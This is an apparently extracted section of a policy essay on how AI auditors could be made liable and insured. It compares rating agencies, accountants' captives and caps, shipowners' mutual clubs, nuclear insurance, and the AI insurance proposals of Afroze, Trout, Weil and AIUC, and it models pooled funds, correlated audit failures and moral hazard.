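Before anyone tried these ideas, Congress exposed credit rating agencies to a much larger risk. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue an expert over false statements in the documents for a public sale of securities, if the expert consented to the use of its work there. Accountants have long faced this liability. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had exempted rating agencies, but the Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption on 22 July 2010.

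The law still required the agencies' written consent, and they refused to give it. Without that consent, sellers of bundled debt could not comply with another SEC rule, which required them to disclose the ratings on which a sale depended. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, and Ford's finance company reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

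The fees help explain why the agencies refused. At the rates Hunt reports, one agency would have earned roughly $760,000 to $1.3 million for rating Ford's deal, while investors could have claimed far more if the deal failed. Rhee adds that no liability insurance was available for this risk and protection against a default would have cost more than the fee.

On the day the exemption ended, Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that SEC staff would let issuers omit ratings from their filings for six months. Ford then went ahead with its sale. In November the SEC extended this relief indefinitely, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter*. American Banker's *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* reported that, according to the American Securitization Forum, a trade group, the public market would otherwise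 have closed in late January. Because the SEC acted so quickly, nobody found out whether the agencies would have given in.

The Massachusetts Attorney General objected that the relief undermined a reform Congress had just passed. Hamilton (2011) wrote that the SEC could instead have recognised new agencies willing to accept liability. That might have worked eventually, but a new agency would have needed staff, a reputation and enough money to pay claims. In 2022, ten organisations and individuals were still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit No-Action Letter*.

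AI auditors could use the same tactic. If a law required developers to hire an IVO and made IVOs liable for large losses, the IVOs could refuse the work, and regulators would have to choose between delaying new models and relaxing the law. A legislature could make acceptance of liability a condition of the licence, but it could not force anyone to apply for one. Auditors would be more likely to apply if the legislature limited their liability to an amount they could insure.

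### Insurers that hire the auditor

Company auditors accept a liability that rating agencies refused. Coffee points out that an auditor's mistake usually affects one company's accounts, while a flawed rating model can affect hundreds of securities. But the company still pays its auditor and may prefer one who asks few questions.

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a way to change who the auditor works for. His financial statement insurance would pay investors who lost money because a company's accounts were false. It would work as follows:

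1. An insurer examines the company and offers a price for a certain amount of cover.
2. Shareholders vote on how much to buy, and the company publishes the cover and its price.
3. The insurer chooses and pays the auditor.
4. If the auditor approves the accounts, the cover takes effect. If not, the company and insurer must renegotiate, or the company goes without.

Suppose a company wants $100 million of insurance cover. Extra audit work would cost $300,000 and reduce the chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected claims would fall by $1 million, so it would have good reason to order the work. A company that hired its own auditor might consider only the extra cost.

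Investors could also use the published price as a warning. If one company paid $500,000 for its cover and a similar company paid $3 million, investors would want to know why. A company that bought no cover might look even worse, which could discourage dishonest managers from opting out.

Payment would depend on false accounts and the losses they caused, so investors, even one in Caparo's position, could be paid without proving that the auditor was negligent or owed them a duty. Someone would still have to decide whether the accounts were false and how much of any fall in the share price they had caused.

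Before the cover took effect, the insurer would want the auditor to find every problem. Afterwards, it might prefer that nobody discovered a mistake, because it would have to pay for it. An auditor who hoped for more work from the insurer could then feel pressure to keep quiet.

The insurance might also be too small to matter in a major fraud. Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, so a $100 million policy would have paid them less than one cent on the dollar. Shareholders would also ultimately pay the premiums themselves. Over time, an investor with shares in hundreds of companies might get back about what they paid in premiums, minus the insurers' costs and profits.

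Insurers might also fail to supervise auditors, given how little cyber insurers did to enforce good security. Under Ronen's proposal, insurers would have more direct control because they would hire the auditor, but they could still compete by ordering cheap audits.

No major market is known to have adopted the scheme. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead created a public board to inspect auditors and gave a committee of independent directors at each listed company the power to hire its auditor. This dealt with some of the same conflicts without requiring a new insurance market. Ronen's voluntary version was also hard to start, because insurers had no claims record to set prices from and the first companies to join would have paid for cover their competitors did without. Some recent proposals would have insurers choose AI auditors.

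### Captive insurers and liability caps

The largest accounting firms have struggled to buy enough ordinary insurance for their biggest claims, so they rely partly on captives, which are insurers owned by a firm or its international network. If a captive holds $200 million and a court awards $500 million, the firm must cover the other $300 million with outside insurance or its own capital.

A captive resembles a mutual with very few members. It lets a firm save for a bad year and may help it buy reinsurance, but most of the money at risk still belongs to the firm's own network. The network therefore has a strong reason to prevent careless audits, but a captive gives victims little protection against a loss large enough to ruin the whole firm.

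Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, leaving four large accounting networks to audit most of the world's biggest companies. Rhee cites the view that US authorities have since hesitated to prosecute accounting firms for fear of losing another. Penalties can be small even after a major failure. The accountants for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl.

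In 2008, the European Commission recommended that EU countries limit auditors' liability, except in cases of deliberate misconduct. Countries could cap the amount auditors owed, make them pay only for the share of the loss they caused, or let companies and auditors agree on a limit. The Commission feared that a huge claim could destroy another large audit firm, and that the risk of being ruined by one mistake would keep smaller firms from auditing listed companies.

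Andersen's collapse is weaker support for a cap on damages than it seems. The firm's clients left after US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, before any court had ordered it to pay for Enron's losses. A cap would not have kept those clients. The stronger argument for a cap is that it could make it easier for smaller firms to get insurance and compete.

A cap can also leave victims with almost nothing. Germany used to limit an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company to €4 million. In 2020, the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in its accounts probably did not exist. The cap equaled about 0.2% of the missing money. The following year, Germany raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies.

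Other designs would tie a firm's liability to its revenue from the client or to investors' losses. Hunt describes two American proposals that would hold auditors and similar firms liable for clients' false statements without proof of negligence. Coffee would cap the payment at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the firm had recently received from the client. With revenue of $2 million and a multiple of ten, the firm would owe at most $20 million. Frank Partnoy would make the firm pay a percentage of investors' losses, agreed in advance and subject to a legal minimum. At 2%, it would owe $6 million on a $300 million loss and $600 million on a $30 billion loss.

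An AI auditor with 20 staff would probably go bankrupt before it had paid the maximum under any of these formulas. A cap would help people harmed by its mistakes only if the auditor also had to carry insurance up to that amount. Coffee's version would be the easier of the two to insure, because the insurer would know the largest possible payment before the audit began.

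## Proposals for mutual pools and compulsory insurance in AI

Most proposals for insuring AI losses cover the companies that build or use AI systems. They treat auditors mainly as a source of information and say little about what auditors would owe for their mistakes.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes pools modelled on shipowners' mutual insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would have the government cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends that developers insure one another. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) would require developers to buy liability insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already combines a safety standard, an audit and an insurance policy.

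| Scheme | Who contributes | What it covers | Who checks the AI system | What the auditor loses by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afroze's pools | Companies that sell or use AI on a large scale | Harm from members' systems, without proof of fault | The pool's staff, and outside auditors for some members | No stated penalty |
| Trout's government cover | Developers, for each training run | Disasters, for which only developers are liable | Experts who answer a survey about risk | Nothing owed to victims |
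| Trout's mutual | AI developers | Members' liability for catastrophes | The mutual | No stated penalty |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The developer's liability | The insurer, or an evaluator it hires | The insurer's future business, and perhaps damages for breach of contract |
| AIUC | Companies that buy its insurance | Losses covered by the policy | Outside evaluators, every quarter | Probably future work |

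### Shipowners' clubs as a model

A shipowner may have to pay for injured crew, ruined cargo or an oil spill. In 1855, when ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover such claims, British shipowners formed the first mutual club to share them. Twelve protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships, according to Afroze. They divide a large claim into layers:

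1. The shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million.
2. All twelve clubs share the next part.
3. Reinsurers pay most of a still larger claim, up to $3.1 billion.
4. The clubs' members everywhere contribute if a claim exceeds that, up to roughly $9 billion.

If a ship causes $60 million of damage, its own club pays $10 million and the twelve clubs share the other $50 million.

Afroze would start with three AI pools, for finance, health care and human resources. Large companies would have to join; an employer, for example, might count as large if it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay more if they used AI on a larger scale, and less if they had good safety practices.

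Each pool would pay the first $50 million of any claim it receives. The three pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. If a diagnostic system used in hundreds of hospitals caused $700 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay $50 million, the three pools would share $450 million, and reinsurers would pay $200 million.

This arrangement suits shipping because a collision in one port rarely causes another elsewhere. AI pools could all suffer from the same fault if their members used the same underlying model. If that fault caused $300 million of harm in each sector, each pool would pay its first $50 million and pass $250 million to the shared layer. The three pools would split that $750 million equally and pay $250 million each, so each would pay as much in total as it would have without sharing.

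Victims would apply directly to a pool without having to prove fault. In the earlier stroke example, the patient could claim his $2 million in care costs even though the developer had been honest and the auditor's legal position was unclear. The pool could then recover the money from a hospital that had ignored a rule on human oversight, or from a developer that had hidden a known flaw.

Afroze describes recovery only from the pool's members. The auditor that tested scans from two hospitals instead of ten is not a member, so it might keep its fee and pay nothing. The pool could try to sue the auditor, but it would probably face the same doubt as the patient about whether the auditor owed it a duty.

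The proposal promises to pay victims directly, whereas a P&I club normally repays a shipowner who has already paid the victim. If the shipowner is bankrupt, victims may get nothing unless a law lets them claim from the club. Paying everyone directly would also cost more. If a hiring tool unfairly rejected 50,000 applicants and the pool paid each a fixed $2,000, the total would be $100 million, twice what the human resources pool would pay on its own.

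### Mutual ownership and moral hazard

Afroze suggests that the clubs avoid moral hazard because every member pays towards a large loss and so has a reason to prevent one. But sharing a loss also reduces what the careless member pays.

Suppose a safety check costs $50,000 and would prevent $500,000 of expected claims. A company that paid all its own claims would run the check. In a mutual of 100 equal members, its share of the saving is only $5,000, so it saves money by skipping the check. The company would gain from running the check only if the mutual had fewer than ten members. The other members want the company to run it, but each of them would also save only $5,000 by making sure that it did.

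The clubs keep members careful more through their rules than through shared ownership. They inspect ships, set safety conditions, and can charge careless owners more or refuse to insure them. The Solicitors Indemnity Fund was also a mutual, but it could not refuse to insure careless firms.

An AI pool with compulsory membership could have the same problem. Afroze would let a pool suspend a member's cover until the member improved its practices. That is a strong penalty, but people harmed during the suspension could lose their protection unless the pool kept paying them and billed the member.

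### The certifiers of the Erika and the Prestige

Shipping has its own auditors, called classification societies, which survey ships and certify that they meet technical rules. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. P&I clubs normally require the certificate, but also inspect ships themselves because they pay if a certified ship causes damage.

The tanker Erika, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. A French court convicted RINA of a pollution offence for its carelessness and fined it €375,000. The courts also made RINA jointly liable with other defendants for about €200 million in damages. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

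The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, had certified the Prestige, a tanker that sank off north-west Spain in November 2002. Spain sued the society in New York and lost on appeal in 2012 because it had not produced enough evidence that the society had been reckless. The appeal court did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty.

The shipowner's membership of a club protected neither society, because clubs insure owners. A pool for AI developers would likewise leave auditors to buy their own insurance, unless its rules expressly covered them.

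Under European law, if a court makes a government pay for the negligence of a society that inspects ships on its behalf, the government can reclaim the money from the society. The government may cap its claim, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. A state that licensed AI auditors could copy this compromise, which gives an insurer a known limit and keeps some of the cost with the auditor.

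### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes that the government insure disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. Developers would pay the government a fee each time they trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. They would be strictly and exclusively liable for these risks, so a victim could not sue a careless auditor.

The United States once charged nuclear operators a fee for similar government cover, set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Operators of plants of the same size therefore paid the same fee, and could not lower it by training their staff better.

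Trout wants the AI fee to depend on risk. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 million. Halving the chance would save the developer $5 million.

Nobody has the data to calculate that chance, so the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Part of the payment depends on an information score:

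information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose everyone predicts that 10% of experts will call a type of model dangerous, but 30% do. Those who called it dangerous score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.10. Those who called it safe score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.90), or about −0.25. Experts usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so each can expect to score best by answering honestly.

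That holds only if experts expect most of the others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would survey mostly independent experts and could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

The method also rewards experts for how their answers compare with other people's, because nobody can check the answers against disasters that have not happened. If every AI auditor relied on the same flawed test, they could all give the same wrong answer without penalty.

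A more basic problem is that Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If nothing else affected the fee, two developers who used the same computing power would pay the same amount, even if one had much better safeguards. The nuclear fees had the same weakness. Rating each developer's risk would fix it, but someone would have to inspect each one.

### Nuclear insurance and a developers' mutual

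Nuclear insurance also offers a model for sharing losses among companies. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US nuclear operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute, with further backing from the federal government.

CSIS reports that a group of researchers and insurers convened by AIUC has sketched an AI version, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers split a $20 billion bill equally, each would owe $4 billion, even if only one of them had caused the disaster.

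A developer facing such a bill would have good reason to watch its competitors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this kind of shared liability could lead AI companies to form mutuals. Many of the largest US law firms have already done so, even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance.

Trout argues that nuclear insurers judged risk well despite having little data. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, or one every four years across 100 reactors, while a government report estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. However, the government also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate.

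An AI mutual would have far fewer members than a shipowners' club, so it could not spread the cost of a catastrophe very widely. Trout accepts this but thinks the main benefit would be that developers would pay for better risk models, inspect one another and require stronger safeguards. An auditor hired by the mutual would also have less reason to please any one developer.

The members could still agree on weak standards that suited all of them. If the mutual could pay at most $20 billion, its members would have little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above that amount. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but that would not stop the board from adopting a lenient rule that every member wanted.

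Large companies may also prefer to insure themselves through captives, as Google and Microsoft already do. Captives give outsiders no independent check and leave smaller developers to find their own cover. Trout suggests that if developers will not form a mutual, the government could require catastrophe insurance and make insurers provide it jointly.

### Insurers in place of developer-chosen auditors

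Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants auditors to have to please someone other than the developer. Like Scholl, he expects auditors to become lenient when developers choose them. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the auditor registration law, has raised the same conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

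Licensing the auditors may not solve this, because a regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell when an audit was too lenient. Weil argues that governments' lack of that knowledge is the reason they want private auditors.

His alternative is to require each developer to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the AI models itself or hire an independent evaluator. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it could lose the developer to a cheaper insurer. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge the models.

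Suppose an evaluator misses a flaw and the insurer pays $40 million to people the model harmed. The evaluator would probably lose the insurer's business. The insurer could also sue for breach of contract, but if the evaluator had capped its liability at $400,000, the insurer would bear at least 99% of the loss. The victims would still receive their money, and the insurer would have good reason to choose a better evaluator next time.

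Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and the arrangement still works because the people a dangerous product would hurt are usually their customers. But an AI model may harm people who never bought it.

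Insurance creates this incentive only if the developer can be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably would not work without liability. Ohio's presumption would undermine the plan, because an insurer that expected most claims to fail would have less reason to check for danger.

Even full liability may not give insurers enough reason to reduce the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, but the insurer's payout is capped at $1 billion. The public's expected loss is $100 million a year, while the insurer's is $1 million. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the public's expected loss by $50 million but the insurer's by only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

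Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect such disasters. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep some direct government oversight. Developers could also share the cost of larger losses, as nuclear operators do. He adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better isolation of models during tests, would reduce the largest risks too.

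Another partial answer is a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put up money in advance, which a separate legal entity would hold as security. The developer would pay the investors regular interest, but if a defined AI disaster occurred, they could lose their money to help cover the damage. The bond would work like an escrow fund financed by investors, so the money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. An auditor might help decide whether a disaster met the definition, so the auditor should not have a stake in the bond.

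Getting enough ordinary insurance may be the hardest step. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million per customer. A developer required to carry $1 billion would need the full limit from 20 insurers, and if they would not sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

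Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much claims data. Insurers could charge more when they were uncertain, and developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to inspect. He would accept high premiums forcing a company to change course. That is reasonable if the price reflects danger, but a weaker defence if insurers do not understand the product.

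### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would make AI safer, mainly because cyber insurers did little to enforce good security. Those insurers also routinely reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks, according to CSIS.

An insurer can also reduce its claims without reducing harm. After some cyber attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. Trout accepts this criticism. An AI insurer could suppress an unfavourable audit in the same way, so he supports laws that require companies to disclose their safeguards and incidents.

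His main reply is that moral hazard matters less when companies already take too little care. A developer may underinvest in safety because it is racing competitors and cannot lose more than it owns. An insurer that has to pay for the developer's mistakes may push it to take more care. Some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require specific protections, such as a second form of identification at login.

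Trout also argues that rough prices can help. If premiums rose with the number of people using a developer's models, the developer would pay more to expand quickly. But a premium based only on the number of users would not reward safer models. It could slow the industry down without giving any company a reason to hire a better auditor.

Accident insurance for workers partly supports his view. After US laws made employers responsible for workplace injuries, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over that period, so the insurers' effect is hard to measure. The cyber evidence is closer to AI because the technology also changes quickly, but the workplace laws assigned liability much more clearly.

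Both sides agree that insurers need better information. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form. If those reports named the audits a company had relied on, they would help insurers see which auditors had missed serious faults.

### AIUC's standard, audit and insurance

AIUC, based in San Francisco, writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test a customer's system every quarter, and the customer needs AIUC-1 certification to get AIUC's insurance. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, became a named policyholder in February 2026, according to CSIS.

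In theory, the insurance gives AIUC a reason to make its certificates strict. Its staff argue in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that business customers want proof of insurance from small AI suppliers, which must then adopt the safeguards insurers require. But they admit that insurers still lack good models of the risks.

Whether the combination removes the conflict of interest depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a customer pays a $100,000 premium, and a proper audit would show that its expected claims are $150,000. An insurer that pays claims itself would lose $50,000 on average by accepting this customer. A firm that arranged the cover through another insurer for a 20% commission would earn $20,000. Unless the second firm shared in the losses, it would have a reason to certify almost anyone.

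The company that writes the standard can also make it easier to pass to sell more certificates. After an accident, it may blame the customer rather than admit the standard was weak. A separate organisation could control the standard, and another insurer could also use it, which would make weaknesses harder to hide.

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among them. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also helped write AIUC's report on insuring AI agents. These ties may give AIUC better information about the models, but they could make it harder for AIUC to be strict with the companies that build them.

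According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that were not written to cover AI agents. AIUC benefits from this finding because it sells cover designed to fill the gap. The insurers now adding AI exclusions do not share that interest, but the exclusions suggest that the exposure worries these insurers too.

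AIUC has also given money to AVERI, the institute founded by Miles Brundage to promote independent AI audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects insurers to become an important source of demand for audits. They might require one before insuring an AI developer or a business that would lose money if its AI system failed.

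### Cover for the auditor's own mistakes

None of these schemes creates a fund for AI auditors' own errors. Developer insurance would fill part of the gap, because people harmed by an AI system could be paid without suing its auditor. It would help less when the auditor caused the harm.

In the earlier example, a testing firm's mistake lets a model copy a retailer's customer records. The retailer's $400,000 loss would probably be outside Afroze's first three pools and far too small for Trout's disaster programme. Under Weil's plan, the developer's insurer would pay if the developer was liable for what its model did. If only the testing firm was at fault, the retailer would need to claim against that firm.

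The most direct response would be to require auditors to carry their own insurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends that bodies overseeing AI assurance providers require professional indemnity cover once the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. That condition matters while insurers can use exclusions as broad as W. R. Berkley's.

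Insurers could also price such policies more easily if they knew what a competent audit had to include. Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

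## How a fund for AI auditors would work, and where moral hazard enters

A fund could pay for AI auditors' own mistakes at a modest cost in an average year. Preparing for a bad year and keeping members careful are harder. All figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 20 auditors form a liability pool. Together they perform 200 audits a year and charge $500,000 for each, so their fees total $100 million. One audit in 100 is deficient, and each deficient audit costs outsiders $5 million. The pool can expect two claims a year, totaling $10 million. To break even, it must collect 10% of fees, or $50,000 per audit.

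Escrow could not replace this levy. As with rating agencies' fees, it works as a retention, the part of a loss the auditor bears, but cannot compensate victims. If a bank held back 20% of each fee, the auditor would forfeit $100,000 for a deficient audit, or 2% of one loss. The bank would hold $20 million from a year's audits but return nearly all of it to auditors whose work was sound, so victims would receive about $200,000 a year in total.

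### The reserve and the shared flaw

If audits fail independently, the pool would face two or fewer claims in about two years out of three. A reserve of $25 million would cover five claims, which is enough in about 98% of years. The 10% levy covers only the average year's claims, so building the reserve would take another 5% of fees for five years.

Suppose many of the auditors rely on the same flawed test, which leads to 15 claims in one year. The claims cost $75 million, three times the reserve. If the auditors' mistakes were independent, that many claims would occur in a year less than once in 100 million years, so managers who assumed independence would not plan for it.

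Suppose auditors' separate mistakes cause one claim a year on average, and a shared flaw has a 1 in 15 chance each year of causing 15 more. The break-even levy is still 10%, but the $25 million reserve now falls short about every 15 years instead of every 60.

A formula from survey sampling shows how quickly the risk grows. Let n be the number of audits and ρ the correlation between any two failures, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means that all the audits fail together. Correlation multiplies the variance of total claims by:

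variance factor = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 200 audits and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 10.95. The standard deviation, a measure of how much claims typically differ from their average, grows by the square root of that factor, from about $7 million to about $23 million a year.

### Evidence of shared flaws

Auditors can easily end up relying on the same bad test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) rejected a popular programming test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later had engineers examine SWE-bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tasks rejected correct programs, while others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Any auditors who had followed it would all have moved from one flawed test to another.

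Other tests have similar faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular tests of AI agents and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. On a test of airline customer service, a program that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which 29 experts found recurring problems with what the tests measured, their tasks and their scoring. These studies show that flaws are common, but they don't show how often a flaw would lead to claims against auditors.

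Adding more AI graders does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven model families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine got the same 51 questions wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Together, the nine provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither study tested safety audits, but an auditor who uses AI models to grade thousands of answers runs a similar risk.

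*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) explains why adding reviewers helps so little. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two independent reviewers would both miss 1%. But if a blind spot in a shared model hides 4.6% of faults from every reviewer who uses that model, a hundred such reviewers would still miss at least 4.6%. The paper derives the 4.6% figure from Kohli's results and treats it as an upper bound on the blind spot.

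If every auditor must use the same test, a claimant can easily prove that one of them skipped it, but a flaw in the test affects all of them. The pool could standardise records and minimum checks while limiting its dependence on any one test. If a flaw that affected all 200 audits would cause 15 claims, the same flaw in a test used for only 40 audits would cause about three, costing $15 million, which the reserve could pay.

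### Why members would skip a useful check

Suppose an extra check costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a deficient audit from 2% to 1%. The check saves an average of $50,000 in losses per audit, so it is worth the money. The pool's figures so far are based on every auditor running it.

As in the mutual of 100 companies described earlier, each member keeps only its share of the saving. If 20 members pay equal levies, each keeps 5%, or $2,500, so an auditor is better off skipping the check.

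The other members face the same choice. If they all skip the check, claims double to $20 million a year and the levy rises to 20% of fees. Each auditor then saves $30,000 per audit on the check but pays $50,000 more in levies. All 20 auditors would be better off if they all ran the check, but each would still save money by skipping it while the others ran it.

An auditor would have to bear at least 60% of the losses from its own mistakes before the check paid for itself, because $30,000 is 60% of $50,000. A retention that large would be $3 million per claim. The average member earns $5 million a year in fees, so at a 10% profit margin, paying $3 million would take six years' profit.

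Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, separates cases where the insurer can observe care from cases where it cannot. If the pool could see which auditors ran the check, it could charge the others more or refuse to cover them. Otherwise, it would have to make each auditor bear part of its own losses. The table compares several versions of both approaches. Each row counts only the penalty named there, and the check is worth running only if the gain is more than $30,000.

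| Arrangement | What an auditor gains by running the check | Does it run the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal levies among 20 members | $2,500 | No |
| Forfeit of $100,000 in escrow | $1,000 | No |
| Forfeit of the whole $500,000 fee | $5,000 | No |
| $3 million in extra contributions after a claim | $30,000 | It breaks even |
| The same, if only one failure in four comes to light | $7,500 | No |
| $400,000 penalty for skipping the check, with reviews of one audit in ten | $40,000 | Yes |

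### Claims records and bigger penalties

Contributions based on an auditor's claims record could spread the $3 million over time, for example at $600,000 a year for five years. That would still exceed the average member's $500,000 profit. An auditor might instead close and reopen under a new name, so the pool would need to apply the old firm's record to the owners' new firm.

A claims record is also weak evidence of how careful a small auditor is. An average member performs 50 audits in five years. If its failure rate is 1%, it has a 40% chance of at least one claim in that time. If its rate is 2%, it still has a 36% chance of none. The extra contributions would therefore fall on many careful auditors and miss many careless ones.

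Danzon's *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice* gives another reason to be cautious about large retentions. Danzon allows for court errors and the cost of legal defence, and finds that the best liability policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible, which is a form of retention. A careful doctor can still lose a case, and would then owe a large deductible because of bad luck. A review panel could likewise wrongly fault an AI auditor whose work met the standard. The pool could keep the automatic retention small and add a penalty only if the records showed that the auditor had skipped required work.

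Every penalty that depends on a claim deters less when failures stay hidden. One answer is a multiplier like the one Hunt suggests for rating agencies. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the usual formula, the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If only one violation in four leads to punishment, the penalty is four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, also tie extra damages to the chance that a wrongdoer will escape liability. At that one-in-four rate, the pool's $3 million penalty would have to rise to $12 million, which is more than two years of an average member's fees and more than most members could pay.

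Hidden failures would also make the pool look better funded than it was. If only one in four failures were discovered, a levy of 2.5% of fees would cover the claims, but three out of four victims would receive nothing.

### Reviewing the work before anything goes wrong

The arrangement in the last row of the table works because reviewers can check whether an auditor followed its standard without waiting for harm. They review one audit in ten. If each review costs $50,000, the 20 reviews a year cost $1 million, or 1% of fees. By keeping all 20 members careful, the reviews could prevent $10 million of losses.

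This result depends on reviewers noticing every skipped check. If they noticed only half, the expected loss from the $400,000 penalty would be $20,000, and auditors would go back to skipping checks. To prevent that, the pool would need to raise the penalty above $600,000 or review more audits.

Members understand the work well enough to review one another, but a reviewer might go easy on a rival that will later review it, or judge the rival harshly to win its clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend an independent "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation. The pool could pay such a body to choose audits for review at random, from both passes and fails.

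Expulsion could deter members more than a fine, because an expelled auditor might lose ten years of profit. But the pool should expel members only for skipped or falsified work. Expelling them after any failure would repeat the fault in Ohio's revocation rule, since even a careful member who does ten audits a year can expect one failure every ten years.

Like California's second verifiers, though, reviewers who trust the same flawed test as the auditor will approve the audit.

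### What an investigator can prove

Investigators had an easier job in some respects under the older schemes for carbon credits and product certificates, because they could measure a tree or inspect an implant. An AI system may have changed or disappeared by the time someone complains.

| | Forest carbon credits | Breast implant certificates | AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor measures | Carbon in trees, compared with a baseline | Whether the design and factory procedures meet the rules | A system's behaviour in tests, or the developer's safety practices |
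| Who can see a failure | Anyone can see a fire, but few can spot an inflated baseline. | Patients, surgeons and inspectors | Often only the developer, who holds the logs |
| How soon it appears | Days for a fire, and perhaps never for a bad baseline | Years | Minutes for a break-in during a test, and possibly years for biased decisions |
| Whether the loss can be replaced in kind | Yes, with another credit | A surgeon can replace an implant but cannot undo an injury. | Rarely, so most victims need money |
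| Who can hide the facts | The project owner | The manufacturer | The developer or the auditor |

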